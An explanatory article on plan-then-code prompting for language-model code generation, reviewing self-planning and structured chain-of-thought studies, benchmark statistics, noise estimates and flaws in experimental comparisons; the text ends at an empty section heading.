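# Writing a short algorithm before the code: when it improves code generated by language models

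## What plan-then-code prompting is and how its effect is measured

In plan-then-code prompting, a large language model first describes the algorithm it will use in plain language, usually as a few numbered steps, and then writes the program. In the alternative, direct generation, the model writes code straight from the problem text. Researchers have studied plan-then-code prompting since the early 2020s, at first under the names self-planning and structured chain of thought (SCoT). They have mostly tested it on small tasks that require one function, or one program that reads some input and prints an answer. Reported effects range from solving twice as many problems to solving fewer overall. Some of this variation is real, and some arises because studies compared different things or counted them differently.

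### Why earlier text changes later code

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software running the model picks one, appends it and repeats. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, write the probability of a whole program Y for a problem X as a product over its tokens:

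$$P(Y|X) = \prod_{t=1}^{|Y|} P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for every token before position $t$, whether prose or code. If the words "remove duplicates first" come before a function, every token of that function is conditioned on them, and a call to Python's `set` becomes more likely even though the model's weights stay the same. Order also matters, because a model that generates code directly may commit to a check on the length of a list in the function's opening lines, before it has produced any text about duplicates.

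Jin and colleagues also describe how much a plan C could help using conditional mutual information, $I(Y;C|X) = H(Y|X) - H(Y|X,C)$, where X is the problem text, Y is the correct program, and the entropy H measures uncertainty about that program. A plan is useful to the extent that it removes uncertainty the problem text left open. A plan of length L with vocabulary size V can carry at most $L\log_2 V$ bits, though a long plan can fill that space with repetition or error. In their experiments, they count solved problems rather than estimate this quantity. The benefit also assumes a reader that makes the best use of the plan, whereas a real coder given a wrong plan may become more confident in the wrong program.

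### The two-stage form

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, write the procedure as two draws:

$$p \sim M_P(p \mid x), \qquad c \sim M_C(c \mid x, p)$$

The planner $M_P$ reads the problem x and produces a plan p. The coder $M_C$ reads the problem and the plan and produces the code c. The planner and coder may be the same model, written $M$. The sign ∼ means "drawn from". A planner that samples its tokens can produce a different plan on every try, and a different plan can lead to a different program.

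Their planning prompt shows what researchers usually want from p. The plan must be short, numbered and clear enough for another programmer to implement. It must preserve the required behaviour, edge cases and output format, and give data structures and control flow in the order of execution. It must not include code, pseudocode, alternative solutions or deliberation. Because such a plan contains the solution but not the search for it, it is far shorter than a reasoning trace. Jin and colleagues put structured plans at roughly 200 to 700 tokens and reflective reasoning at 2,000 to 7,000.

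### A worked example

Problem 90 of the HumanEval benchmark calls for the second smallest element of a list. A direct prompt, slightly reworded, looks like this:

```
Complete this Python function.

def next_smallest(lst):
    """Find the second smallest element in a list of integers.
    If the list has none, the result is None.

    next_smallest([1, 1]) == None
    next_smallest([5, 1, 4, 3, 2]) == 2
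    """
```

The wording leaves unclear whether the second smallest element of [1, 1] is 1 or doesn't exist. The first sample case shows that only distinct values count, so this list has none. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of plausible but wrong model-written programs, includes a program that gets this wrong. It returns None for lists shorter than two, and otherwise sorts a copy and returns the item at index 1, so [1, 1] gives 1. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2024) shows a more basic mistake by the model DeepSeek-Coder2. Its program makes the same length check but returns the item at index 1 without sorting, so [5, 1, 4, 3, 2] gives 1 instead of 2.

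A contract for the function states what goes in and what must come out, without saying how:

```
Input:   lst, a list of integers; may be empty, unsorted or
         contain repeats
Output:  an integer, or None
Ensures: the result is the smallest value strictly greater than
         the minimum of lst; None if lst has fewer than two
         distinct values
```

A plan states how:

```
1. Collect the distinct values of the list.
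2. If there are fewer than two distinct values, return None.
3. Sort the distinct values in ascending order.
4. Return the second value in the sorted order.
```

A coder that follows the plan step by step produces:

```python
def next_smallest(lst):
    distinct = set(lst)
    if len(distinct) < 2:
        return None
    ordered = sorted(distinct)
    return ordered[1]
```

For [1, 1], the set holds one value, so the function returns None. For [5, 1, 4, 3, 2], the sorted values begin 1, 2, so the function returns 2. Nearly all of the plan's value is in its first two steps. If the plan had begun "if the list has fewer than two elements, return None", code that followed it would have reproduced the bug that Gu and colleagues printed. The problem is easy, and current models will usually solve it without a plan, but it has the parts that matter in harder cases: an ambiguous phrase, an example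 that resolves it, and a step where a plan can interpret the phrase correctly or incorrectly.

### What varies between studies

Experiments that all go by the name of planning differ in at least four settings.

Plan-then-code methods differ in how many calls they make to the model. A single prompt can request both the plan and the code, so the model writes the code as a continuation of its own plan. The loosest version, zero-shot chain of thought, just adds "Let's think step by step" to the problem. With two calls, the researcher copies the plan from the first response into a new prompt, and can then swap the planning model or hold the plan fixed. Wang and colleagues used two calls, drawing three plans per problem from each planning model and giving the same three to every coding model.

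It also matters which model writes the plan, and labels can be misleading about this. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, the "Self-Planning" condition gave all six coding models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and four Qwen models from Alibaba, plans written by GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. These are external plans in the ordinary sense. A gain in this condition is evidence about receiving a plan from GPT-5-Mini, but only weak evidence about a 7-billion-parameter model planning for itself.

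The second prompt can include or omit the problem text x. The formula above includes it, since the coder conditions on both x and p. Without x, the coder draws from $M_C(c \mid p)$ and gets all its information about the problem from the plan. In the example, the second prompt would then lack the sample case [1, 1], which is the only evidence that repeats do not count.

Finally, many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long reasoning trace before the answer. When this mode is on, "direct generation" already includes much planning, so an extra plan has less to add. Wang and colleagues switched it off for both the planner and the coder. This isolates the effect of the written plan, but it also tests the models in a weaker setting than many users would choose.

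### Pass@1 and the benchmarks

Nearly all these studies report pass@1, the share of problems for which a single generated program passes all tests:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{program } i \text{ passes every test}]$$

Pass@1 is the simplest case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate that chance from n samples, r of them correct, as $1-\binom{n-r}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. For k = 1, this is r/n. There is no partial credit, so a program that fails one test in a thousand scores the same as one that does not run.

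The score is also only as reliable as the tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a program ChatGPT wrote to return the sorted common elements of two lists. The program sorts the elements and then converts the result to a set, which loses the order, but it still passed every HumanEval test for the problem.

The benchmarks that matter for the evidence on planning are these:

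- HumanEval has 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand, each with a function signature, a docstring (the comment describing the function) and 7.7 tests on average.
- HumanEval+, from Liu and colleagues, keeps the same 164 problems and raises the tests to about 764 each.
- MBPP consists of 974 entry-level Python tasks by crowdworkers, with about three tests each, by the count of Jin and colleagues.
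- MHPP is harder: 210 hand-made problems in seven challenge categories, which Jin and colleagues put at 168 words of description and 14 tests on average.
- BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that call functions from 139 libraries, according to *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024). Each comes in two wordings, a structured docstring or a plain request, with 5.6 tests on average, as *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports.
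- LiveCodeBench, by Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collects contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces with their release dates, so that researchers can pick problems newer than a model's training data. Wang and colleagues use 175 of them, from January to April 2025.
- Code2Bench takes recent functions from public GitHub repositories. Its self-contained Python part has 217 tasks with about 500 generated tests each, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Code2Bench*, describe.
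- TACO is a large set of competitive-programming problems with labels for the algorithms they call for.

### How much of a difference is noise

These collections are small, and scores on them move by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. For a pass rate s on n problems, the standard error is then

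$$SE = \sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$$

A score of 80% on the 164 problems of HumanEval has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/164}$, or 3.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 74% to 86%. For the same score, the standard error would be 3.0 points on 175 LiveCodeBench problems, 2.7 on the 217 problems of Code2Bench and 1.2 on all of BigCodeBench.

Each of the two scores being compared has its own error. If two HumanEval scores near 80% are treated as independent, they must differ by almost 9 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Many reported effects of planning are smaller than that.

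Comparisons are more precise when both methods are tested on the same problems, as they are in nearly every study of planning. Hard problems tend to be hard with or without a plan, so much of the variation is common to the two scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Miller recommends analyzing the difference on each problem. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval at 50% accuracy. To be distinguishable from noise, a difference must reach 11 points in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one. If the researcher also averages many answers per question, 2 to 4 points can be enough. Averaging removes only the noise that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. The three plans per problem in Wang and colleagues' study reduce that noise somewhat, but not the noise that comes from using a sample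 of 175 problems.

### Problems gained and problems lost

For pass/fail results on the same problems, the standard paired test is McNemar's. Let g be the number of problems that pass only with the plan, and r the number of regressions, which pass only without it. The change in pass@1 is $(g-r)/N$. Problems with the same result under both methods drop out of the test. If the plan made no difference, each of the remaining g + r problems would be as likely to be a gain as a regression, like a coin toss, and so the exact two-sided p-value is

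$$p = \min\{1,\; 2\Pr[B \geq \max(g,r)]\}, \qquad B \sim \text{Binomial}(g+r,\, 0.5)$$

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a made-up example in which an old and a new method each attempt 20 problems. Both solve 7 and both fail 4. The new method solves 8 that the old one fails, and fails 1 that the old one solves, so the score rises from 40% to 75%. If each of the 9 problems where the results differ were equally likely to favor either method, the chance of 8 or more favoring the new one would be 10/512, which doubles to p = 0.039 for a two-sided test. With so few problems, even a 35-point gain is only just significant at the usual 0.05 level.

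*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) uses HumanEval+ to test extra prompt instructions, such as output formats and personas. It does not test plans, but the same arithmetic applies. For GPT-4o-mini, adding a persona and an urgent tone to a prompt that already required JSON output lowered pass@1 from 79.3% to 73.2% (p = 0.076). The reported odds ratio of 2.25 implies that the model failed 18 problems it had previously solved and solved 8 it had previously failed. A six-point drop on this benchmark can therefore be compatible with chance. A larger drop in the same study, from 82.9% to 73.2%, implies 22 problems lost and 6 gained (p = 0.004).

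Whether the six-point difference is statistically significant at the 0.05 level depends on the formula used. The paper gives the common approximation $\chi^2 = (b-c)^2/(b+c)$, where b and c are the two counts of changed problems. For counts of 18 and 8, this gives a p-value just under 0.05, while the reported 0.076 matches the exact binomial version of the test.

The net change also hides how many problems were gained and how many were lost. Losing ten problems and gaining none would produce the same six-point drop, with p = 0.002. If planning fixes 30 problems and breaks 30, pass@1 stays the same, but planning would still be useful to anyone who could tell the two groups apart in advance.

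When a study tests each problem under many conditions or with several plans, the results for the same problem are not independent. For example, three plans for each of 175 problems give 525 results, but from only 175 problems. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of code for data analysis, accounts for this by resampling whole queries (304 in total) to compute its confidence intervals.

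### Relative change and percentage points

A rise from 20% to 25% is a gain of 5 percentage points, or a relative gain of 25%. A rise from 80% to 85% is also 5 points, but a relative gain of only about 6%. Papers report both kinds of figure, often with the same percent sign. For the same gain in points, the relative figure is larger when the baseline is lower.

The LiveCodeBench results of Wang and colleagues clearly show how the size of a gain depends on the unit and the baseline. The small model Gemma-3-4B scored 17.14% when coding from its own plans and 19.62% when coding from Qwen3-4B's plans. The paper reports this as +14.4%, which is a relative gain. The absolute difference is 2.5 percentage points, or between four and five of the 175 problems. With no plan, Gemma-3-4B scored 18.86%, so Qwen3-4B's plans improved on direct generation by 0.8 points, or a little over one problem. That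 is smaller than the standard error of the direct score alone, which is 3 points.

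## The first methods and the gains they reported

Plan-then-code prompting grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, a 2022 technique for arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. The user puts a few solved problems in the prompt, with the reasoning written out before each answer, and the model continues the pattern on a new problem. Putting examples in the prompt instead of training the model on them is called few-shot prompting.

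Adding reasoning steps to the examples in a prompt did little for code at first. ChatGPT solved 52.47% of HumanEval after seeing three requests paired with programs, and 53.29% when the examples also had reasoning steps. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites that 0.82-point gain as a reason to look for a better format. *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposes another format. Both teams worked at Peking University and shared two members, Ge Li and Zhi Jin, so their results are not fully independent.

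In 2022, the developers of the CodeGen models prompted them with human-written steps in plain language, one step at a time. In both 2023 methods, the model writes the steps itself and then writes the whole program at once.

### The case for decomposition

A request describes what a program should do, and the model must work out how. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is easy when the request maps directly onto a few lines of code and hard when it combines several problems. A plan should then help by splitting the request into subproblems that are each easy to solve, and by giving the model an outline of the solution without the detail of the code.

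By the same argument, ordinary chain of thought should help less. A full set of reasoning steps for a program is the program written in English, so writing it correctly is about as hard as writing the code. A plan is easier to get right only if it is less detailed than the code.

One of their examples is a HumanEval problem about a "special factorial", the product of all the factorials from 1! to n!. With direct generation, the model wrote an ordinary factorial function and ignored the special definition. With chain of thought, it wrote much the same program. With a plan, it wrote the ordinary factorial as a helper function and then built the special one from it.

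### Self-planning, step by step

The prompt for the planning phase starts with eight programming problems, each followed by a plan that the researchers wrote by hand. They followed four rules:

- The plan is a numbered list.
- Each step is one easily implemented subtask, phrased as a command.
- Steps stay at a high level: "check if a number is prime" is a good step, and an account of trial division is not.
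- Steps run in order, but may contain conditions and loops.

The new problem comes after these examples, and the model writes a plan for it. In the implementation phase, the same model receives the problem and the plan, without the examples, and writes the program. Jiang and colleagues used the most likely token at each position, so the model produced one plan and one program for each problem.

Their showcase is a function that returns the n-th Fibonacci number that is also prime. Under direct generation, the model copied the five sample answers from the problem text into the code, then computed plain Fibonacci numbers and never tested for primes. A plan for the problem, slightly reworded, is:

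```
1. Write a helper that tests whether a number is prime.
2. Generate the Fibonacci numbers in order.
3. Test each one, and count down from n whenever one is prime.
4. When the count reaches zero, return that number.
```

This problem and its plan are also among the eight examples in the prompt, so the showcase is poor evidence that the model can plan a solution to a problem it has not seen. This does not affect the scores, because the researchers left the prompt examples out of the evaluation.

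### What self-planning scored

The main experiments used code-davinci-002, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model from the Codex family. The table gives pass@1 in percent. MBPP-sanitized is a hand-checked set of 427 MBPP problems. The two "ET" versions add more than 100 tests to each problem.

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval-ET | MBPP-sanitized | MBPP-ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation, no examples | 48.1 | 37.2 | 49.8 | 37.7 |
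| Few-shot, examples with code only | 52.6 | 44.2 | 53.5 | 38.2 |
| Chain of thought | 53.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 39.6 |
| Self-planning | 60.3 | 46.2 | 55.7 | 41.9 |
| Plan derived from the reference solution | 74.4 | 57.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |

The headline claims for self-planning are relative gains of up to 25.4% over direct generation and 11.9% over chain of thought. Both come from HumanEval, where they amount to 12.2 and 6.4 percentage points. Of the 156 problems left after eight were set aside for the prompt, self-planning solved 94, chain of thought 84 and direct generation 75. Sida Wang estimates that a paired difference on HumanEval must reach about 8 points to be distinguishable from noise, and only the gain over direct generation is that large.

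The stricter tests in HumanEval-ET weaken the comparison further. Self-planning solved 72 problems and chain of thought solved 71. Of the 94 self-planning programs that passed the original tests, 22 failed the added ones, compared with 13 of 84 for chain of thought. So most of self-planning's lead over chain of thought came from programs that were not fully correct. Its lead over direct generation held up better, at 9 points.

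The gain also shrank when the model had more attempts. On pass@10, direct generation scored 75.0% and self-planning 76.3%. The model could already write correct programs for most of these problems, and a plan mainly made it more likely to do so on the first attempt. Pass@1 rose by 10.9 points for Java and 10.1 for Go but only 2.6 for JavaScript, using the same Python-oriented example plans.

To test the decomposition argument, the researchers counted the helper functions in the generated programs. Direct generation produced 1, chain of thought 9 and self-planning 37. They also selected 58 problems that combine several goals, like the prime Fibonacci task. Direct generation solved 11 of them, chain of thought 18 and self-planning 40.

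This is the best evidence in the paper for decomposition, although the researchers chose the 58 problems themselves. If the counts come from the same runs as the main scores, self-planning solved 54 of the remaining problems and direct generation solved 64. The overall gain of 19 problems would then combine a gain of 29 on compound requests with a loss of 10 on the rest. The researchers do not discuss this possibility.

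Ten developers with two to five years of Python experience also rated programs for 50 HumanEval tasks, on scales from 0 to 4. They rated self-planning above direct generation and chain of thought for correctness. For readability, they rated it above every other method and above the benchmark's reference solutions. Jiang and colleagues credit the readability partly to the outline of planned steps that accompanies the code, so the raters were to some extent judging the plan. The developers also rated self-planning above chain of thought for robustness, meaning sensible handling of unusual inputs. That rating is hard to reconcile with the results on the stricter tests.

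### Structured chain of thought

Li and colleagues thought instead that chain of thought did so little for code because its steps were too unlike code. If one step is to go through a list of lists and a later step is to go through a list, the reader cannot tell which of the following steps belong inside which loop. Their remedy relies on Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini's 1966 theorem that any program can be built from three structures: sequences of steps, branches where a condition decides which steps run, and loops that repeat steps until a condition ends them. An SCoT plan states the inputs and outputs, then uses these three structures, nested and indented as in code, with the operations written in plain language.

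The method uses two prompts. The first contains three example requests with hand-written SCoTs, an instruction to write a rough solution using the three structures, and the new request. The second contains the same examples with their code added, followed by the new request and the SCoT the model has just written. It also includes an instruction to check the SCoT before coding and a warning that the SCoT may contain errors.

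One example in these prompts is a function that finds the first repeated character in a string. Slightly reworded, the steps are:

```
for each character c in the text:
    if c occurs more than once in the text:
        return c
return None
```

The code in the same example instead records each character it reads and returns the first one it reads again. For the string "abba", the plan gives "a" and the code gives "b". The request allows both readings, but the example shows the model a program that doesn't follow its plan.

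Li and colleagues tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) and Codex (code-davinci-002, which Jiang and colleagues also used). They estimated pass@1 from 20 generated programs per problem. MBCPP is a C++ counterpart of MBPP.

| Method | ChatGPT: HumanEval | MBPP | MBCPP | Codex: HumanEval | MBPP | MBCPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 49.73 | 37.07 | 47.53 | 40.20 | 27.07 | 40.25 |
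| Few-shot | 52.47 | 40.00 | 52.58 | 42.93 | 33.17 | 44.12 |
| Chain of thought | 53.29 | 41.83 | 53.51 | 43.79 | 35.66 | 45.79 |
| SCoT | 60.64 | 46.98 | 57.06 | 49.82 | 38.29 | 48.34 |

SCoT's largest relative gain over chain of thought was 13.79%, or 7.35 points, for ChatGPT on HumanEval. Across the six columns, SCoT beat chain of thought by 2.6 to 7.4 points and direct generation by 8.1 to 11.2. Its lead over chain of thought on HumanEval barely changed when the researchers swapped the example problems or had other people write the example plans. As with self-planning, the lead shrank with more attempts. Within five tries, ChatGPT solved 77.32% of the problems with SCoT and 75.52% with chain of thought.

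In a separate study, ten developers rated 800 programs written by ChatGPT, 200 from each method, on scales from 0 to 2. SCoT averaged 1.41 for correctness, against 1.23 for chain of thought and 1.01 for direct generation. For maintainability it averaged 1.87, against 1.62 for chain of thought.

The two teams' explanations conflict, since Jiang and colleagues wanted plans more abstract than code and Li and colleagues wanted plans that resembled code more closely. Their side experiments suggest a middle ground. When Li and colleagues replaced SCoT with full pseudocode, ChatGPT's HumanEval score fell from 60.64% to 55.23%. When Jiang and colleagues cut their plans to a few keywords per step, the score rose slightly, from 60.3% to 61.5%. Neither result suggests that a plan needs much detail.

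### What the comparisons did not control

The main reported gain for self-planning comes from comparing a prompt with eight examples to a prompt with none. Examples help even without plans, because they show the model what kind of answer the benchmark requires. Jiang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, using code-only examples from the same eight problems as the baseline. The gain over that baseline was 7.7 points on HumanEval, down from 12.2, and 2.0 points on HumanEval-ET. Li and colleagues gave three examples to every method except direct generation, and SCoT's gain over few-shot prompting for ChatGPT on HumanEval was 8.2 points.

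Neither team gave direct generation the same token budget as its own method. In the self-planning experiments, direct generation used about 172 input and output tokens per problem, while self-planning used nearly 2,000. Extra text alone does not explain the gain, because chain of thought used more tokens than self-planning and scored lower. With zero-shot chain of thought and a second call for the code, the model generated 382 tokens per problem, more than three times as many as with self-planning, and scored 50.6%.

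A less visible problem with the SCoT experiments is that the baseline code and the SCoT code were generated at different temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one. Li and colleagues generated the baseline programs at 0.8, but for SCoT they used 0.8 for the plans and 0 for the code. This difference could matter a good deal. With direct generation, code-davinci-002 scored 40.20% at 0.8 in Li and colleagues' experiments and 48.1% at 0 in those of Jiang and colleagues, though the prompts and problem sets were not identical.

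Temperature probably does not explain the whole SCoT gain. Li and colleagues also tested a variant that kept the two-step procedure but replaced the three structures with ordinary reasoning steps, and ChatGPT scored 55.67% on HumanEval with it. If the variant used the same temperature settings, about 5 of the 7.35 points came from the structures, and the rest could have come from the settings or other parts of the method.

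Both teams also used models that were weak by today's standards. Jin and colleagues later re-tested both plan formats and found that GPT-5 solves 95.73% of HumanEval with direct generation. That leaves at most 4.3 points to gain, so a 12-point improvement is no longer possible. The original experiments also can't be repeated through OpenAI's public service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company had withdrawn code-davinci-002 by January 2024 and the ChatGPT version by September 2024.

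The most important gap is that neither team reported how many of the model's plans were correct, or gave a model a deliberately wrong plan. Jiang and colleagues came closest in the last row of their table. They had the model write a plan from the reference program's steps, then gave the coder only this plan and the problem. The score on HumanEval rose to 74.4%, 14.1 points above self-planning. But a plan made from the answer can contain a choice of algorithm, or an edge case, that isn't in the problem text.

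They also tried the method on code-cushman-001, a model with 13 billion parameters. It scored 34.0% with direct generation, 30.1% with its own plans and 44.9% with plans from code-davinci-002. The smaller model's own plans should have helped if the act of planning were enough. The scores are consistent with plans needing to be correct, but the researchers did not check whether the smaller model's plans were worse, so it remains unclear whether a model does better because it plans before it codes or because its plan is right.

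## Gains by task difficulty and model size

The first experiments on planning used models that are weak by today's standards, and did not show whether stronger models still benefit from it. In December 2025, Jin and colleagues published a broader comparison of five prompting styles on six models, from a 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-5. GPT-5-Mini wrote the plans for all six models, even in the condition called "Self-Planning".

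The coders were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-5 and four Qwen models. Besides direct generation, each coder worked in four ways:

- with the instruction "Let's think step by step", so that it wrote its own reasoning;
- with a numbered plan from GPT-5-Mini, which had seen three examples;
- with an SCoT from GPT-5-Mini, also after three examples;
- with a long reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1, a model that its developers trained to explore a problem and correct itself.

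The table gives pass@1 in percent, averaged over the six coders, with the benchmarks ordered by direct score. Two benchmarks are new here. OpenEval has 178 problems that require several steps of logic, and CodeHarmony has 153 test problems that language models generated from open-source code.

| Benchmark | Direct | Step by step | Plan | SCoT | R1 trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 26.1 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 22.5 | 30.9 |
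| MHPP | 39.0 | 40.1 | 56.9 | 55.2 | 53.7 |
| OpenEval | 47.6 | 46.2 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | 56.6 | 55.2 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| CodeHarmony | 67.3 | 65.7 | 65.5 | 65.3 | 64.2 |
| HumanEval | 86.3 | 83.9 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| Average | 53.8 | 52.0 | 57.7 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

Jin and colleagues report averages of 54.1 for direct generation, 52.0 for step-by-step generation, 57.6 for plans, 56.7 for SCoT and 58.9 for R1 traces. Their direct figure is slightly too high because, in their row of averages, they swapped the direct and step-by-step scores for each of two coding models, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

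The paper's abstract reports an average gain of "5–12%" from structured methods. In the paper's averages, plans added 3.5 percentage points, SCoT 2.6 and R1 traces 4.8, or relative gains of about 6%, 5% and 9%. No average over the six coders comes to 12%. The nearest match is the 12.65-point gain for GPT-3.5 alone with R1 traces.

The R1 traces also used roughly ten times as many tokens as the plans, and they led to about one more solved problem in a hundred. A trace that long may contain a finished solution, leaving the coder little to do but copy it. With R1 traces, GPT-3.5's HumanEval score rose from 68.3% to 95.7%, the same as GPT-5's.

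The instruction "Let's think step by step" lowered the average score by 1.8 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that unguided reasoning is systematically harmful, but more than half of the total loss comes from two of the 36 comparisons. The two Qwen3 coders each fell from 31.8% to 14.2% on BigCodeBench. These models differ greatly in size yet have identical scores there and on HumanEval (86.0%), so an error in the experiment is possible. The two weakest coders gained about a point from the instruction, which isn't visible in the swapped averages. In earlier experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the two-call version of this prompt also did slightly better than direct generation.

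### Difficulty does not predict the gain

Jin and colleagues' scores don't fit well with their conclusion that plans help more on harder tasks. From the benchmark with the lowest direct score to the one with the highest, the average gains from plans were 0.8, 17.9, 2.0, −1.2, −1.8 and 5.7 points. The gain was almost zero on the hardest benchmark and second-largest on the easiest.

MHPP accounts for most of the overall effect. All six coders improved on it, by 11 to 29 percentage points. GPT-3.5 rose from 23.8% to 52.4%, and even GPT-5 rose from 57.1% to 68.1%, a net gain of 23 problems out of 210. By the usual approximation for McNemar's test, GPT-5's gain is statistically significant if the plans changed the pass/fail result on at most 137 problems.

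The way people wrote these problems may explain why plans help so much. *MHPP* (2024) forbade its annotators to copy or paraphrase problems from public websites. The challenge categories include newly defined terms, intricate instructions and edge cases, and the descriptions are long. A planner that turns such a description into a short ordered list leaves the coder much less to interpret. Scores for each of the seven categories would be a good test of this explanation.

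BigCodeBench is hard because a coder has to know how library functions behave. Its tasks call functions from 2.8 libraries on average, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026). Plans made little difference there, and SCoT lowered the scores of five of the six coders. Qwen3-Coder-30B's score fell the most, from 31.8% to 22.3%. SCoT's format of sequences, branches and loops may direct attention to control flow when the difficult part is choosing the right library call.

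Jin and colleagues also report consistent gains of 8 to 13% from R1 traces on BigCodeBench, but in their results table only the two weakest coding models gained that much. The scores of the other four changed by −1.4 to +3.4 points.

On MBPP, whose tasks are mostly simple, plans lowered the scores of four coders by 2.2 to 4.6 points and raised those of the other two. On CodeHarmony, five of six coders did worse with plans. GPT-3.5 lost the most, falling from 70.6% to 64.7%. Without plans, it had scored higher than GPT-5, so the benchmark is probably measuring something besides programming ability, such as how closely a program matches the conventions of the model-written problems.

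### Baselines that look too low

One of the largest gains depends on a doubtful baseline. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 8.57% of MHPP (18 of 210 problems) with direct generation and 37.14% with plans. But *Seed-Coder* (2025), a technical report on a rival model, lists a score of 26.7% for the same model without external plans. Against that baseline, its gain would be about 10 points instead of 29, and the average MHPP gain for the six coders would fall from 17.9 points to 14.9. Prompting with "Let's think step by step" alone raised the score to 21.9%, which also suggests that many of the direct answers failed for some reason other than a missing algorithm. For example, the model may have given its answers in a form that the test software could not use.

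The same coder's HumanEval results raise a similar doubt. Jin and colleagues measured 78.0% with direct generation and 86.0% with SCoT, but *Seed-Coder* reports 88.4% without SCoT. A different prompt or different test software can evidently affect the score as much as a plan does. Comparisons within Jin and colleagues' study are still informative because every method used the same coder, but a plan can raise a score simply by getting the coder to answer in the expected form.

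A related problem probably affects the MBPP scores. All 30 in the study lie between 50.6% and 62.4%, whichever coder or method produced them. *Seed-Coder* reports 83.5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a cleaned set of 399 tasks with function signatures. *MultiPL-E* (2022) points out that the original MBPP problems do not include signatures. If the prompts behind the 30 scores also lacked them, a correct program could fail because it had the wrong function name or took its inputs in the wrong order, and planning the algorithm would not fix that.

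Jin and colleagues also give the wrong number of BigCodeBench tasks. They report about 1,140, but every score is a multiple of 1/148 (18.24%, for example, is 27 of 148), and BigCodeBench has an official hard subset of exactly 148 tasks. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) gives 18.2% on that subset and 41.0% on the full set, so the study almost certainly used the hard subset. With 148 tasks, each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, compared with little more than 1 point for 1,140 tasks. SCoT's losses on BigCodeBench range from 2 to 14 tasks per coder, and the smaller ones could easily be due to chance.

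### Which models gained

The published percentages and benchmark sizes are enough to calculate how many problems each coder solved. The last two columns of the table below show the net change when the coder received a plan, which is the number of problems it newly solved minus the number it no longer solved. The spacing between MBPP scores implies 500 tasks, for a total of 1,353 problems per coder.

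| Coder | Direct, average % | With plan, average % | Net change on MHPP (210) | Net change on the rest (1,143) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.6 | 49.8 | +60 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.7 | 55.2 | +60 | +50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56.8 | 58.5 | +29 | −16 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 56.9 | 60.0 | +25 | +28 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8 | 61.1 | +23 | −13 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 60.0 | 61.6 | +29 | −18 |

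The six coders solved a net 257 more problems with plans than without, 226 of them on MHPP. On the other five benchmarks, three of the four stronger coders solved slightly fewer problems with plans. GPT-5 gained about 1 point on average, solving 23 more problems on MHPP and 13 fewer on the other benchmarks.

The two coders with the lowest direct scores gained the most, 6 and 9 points on average. Jin and colleagues describe this as an effect of model size, but the number of parameters predicts the gain poorly. Qwen3-Coder-30B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion of its parameters on each token. Its direct score matches that of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which uses all its parameters on every token, but it gained more from plans. The coder's direct score seems to matter more than its size. Plans also have less room to help when the planner is barely better than the coder, or worse,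 and GPT-5-Mini is a smaller version of GPT-5.

Shared plans also narrowed the gap between larger and smaller coders. Jin and colleagues paired each smaller coder with a larger one from the same developer and gave both the same SCoTs. With direct generation, the larger coders solved 177 more problems than the smaller ones across four benchmarks, as their scores imply. With the SCoTs, the lead was 60, as the larger coder alone solved the problem in 117 cases and the smaller alone in 57. Jin and colleagues take this remaining lead as evidence that small models cannot extract all the information in a plan, but the SCoTs closed about two-thirds of the gap, presumably because GPT-5-Mini had already done part of the work on which the models differ.

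### The same template from a weaker planner

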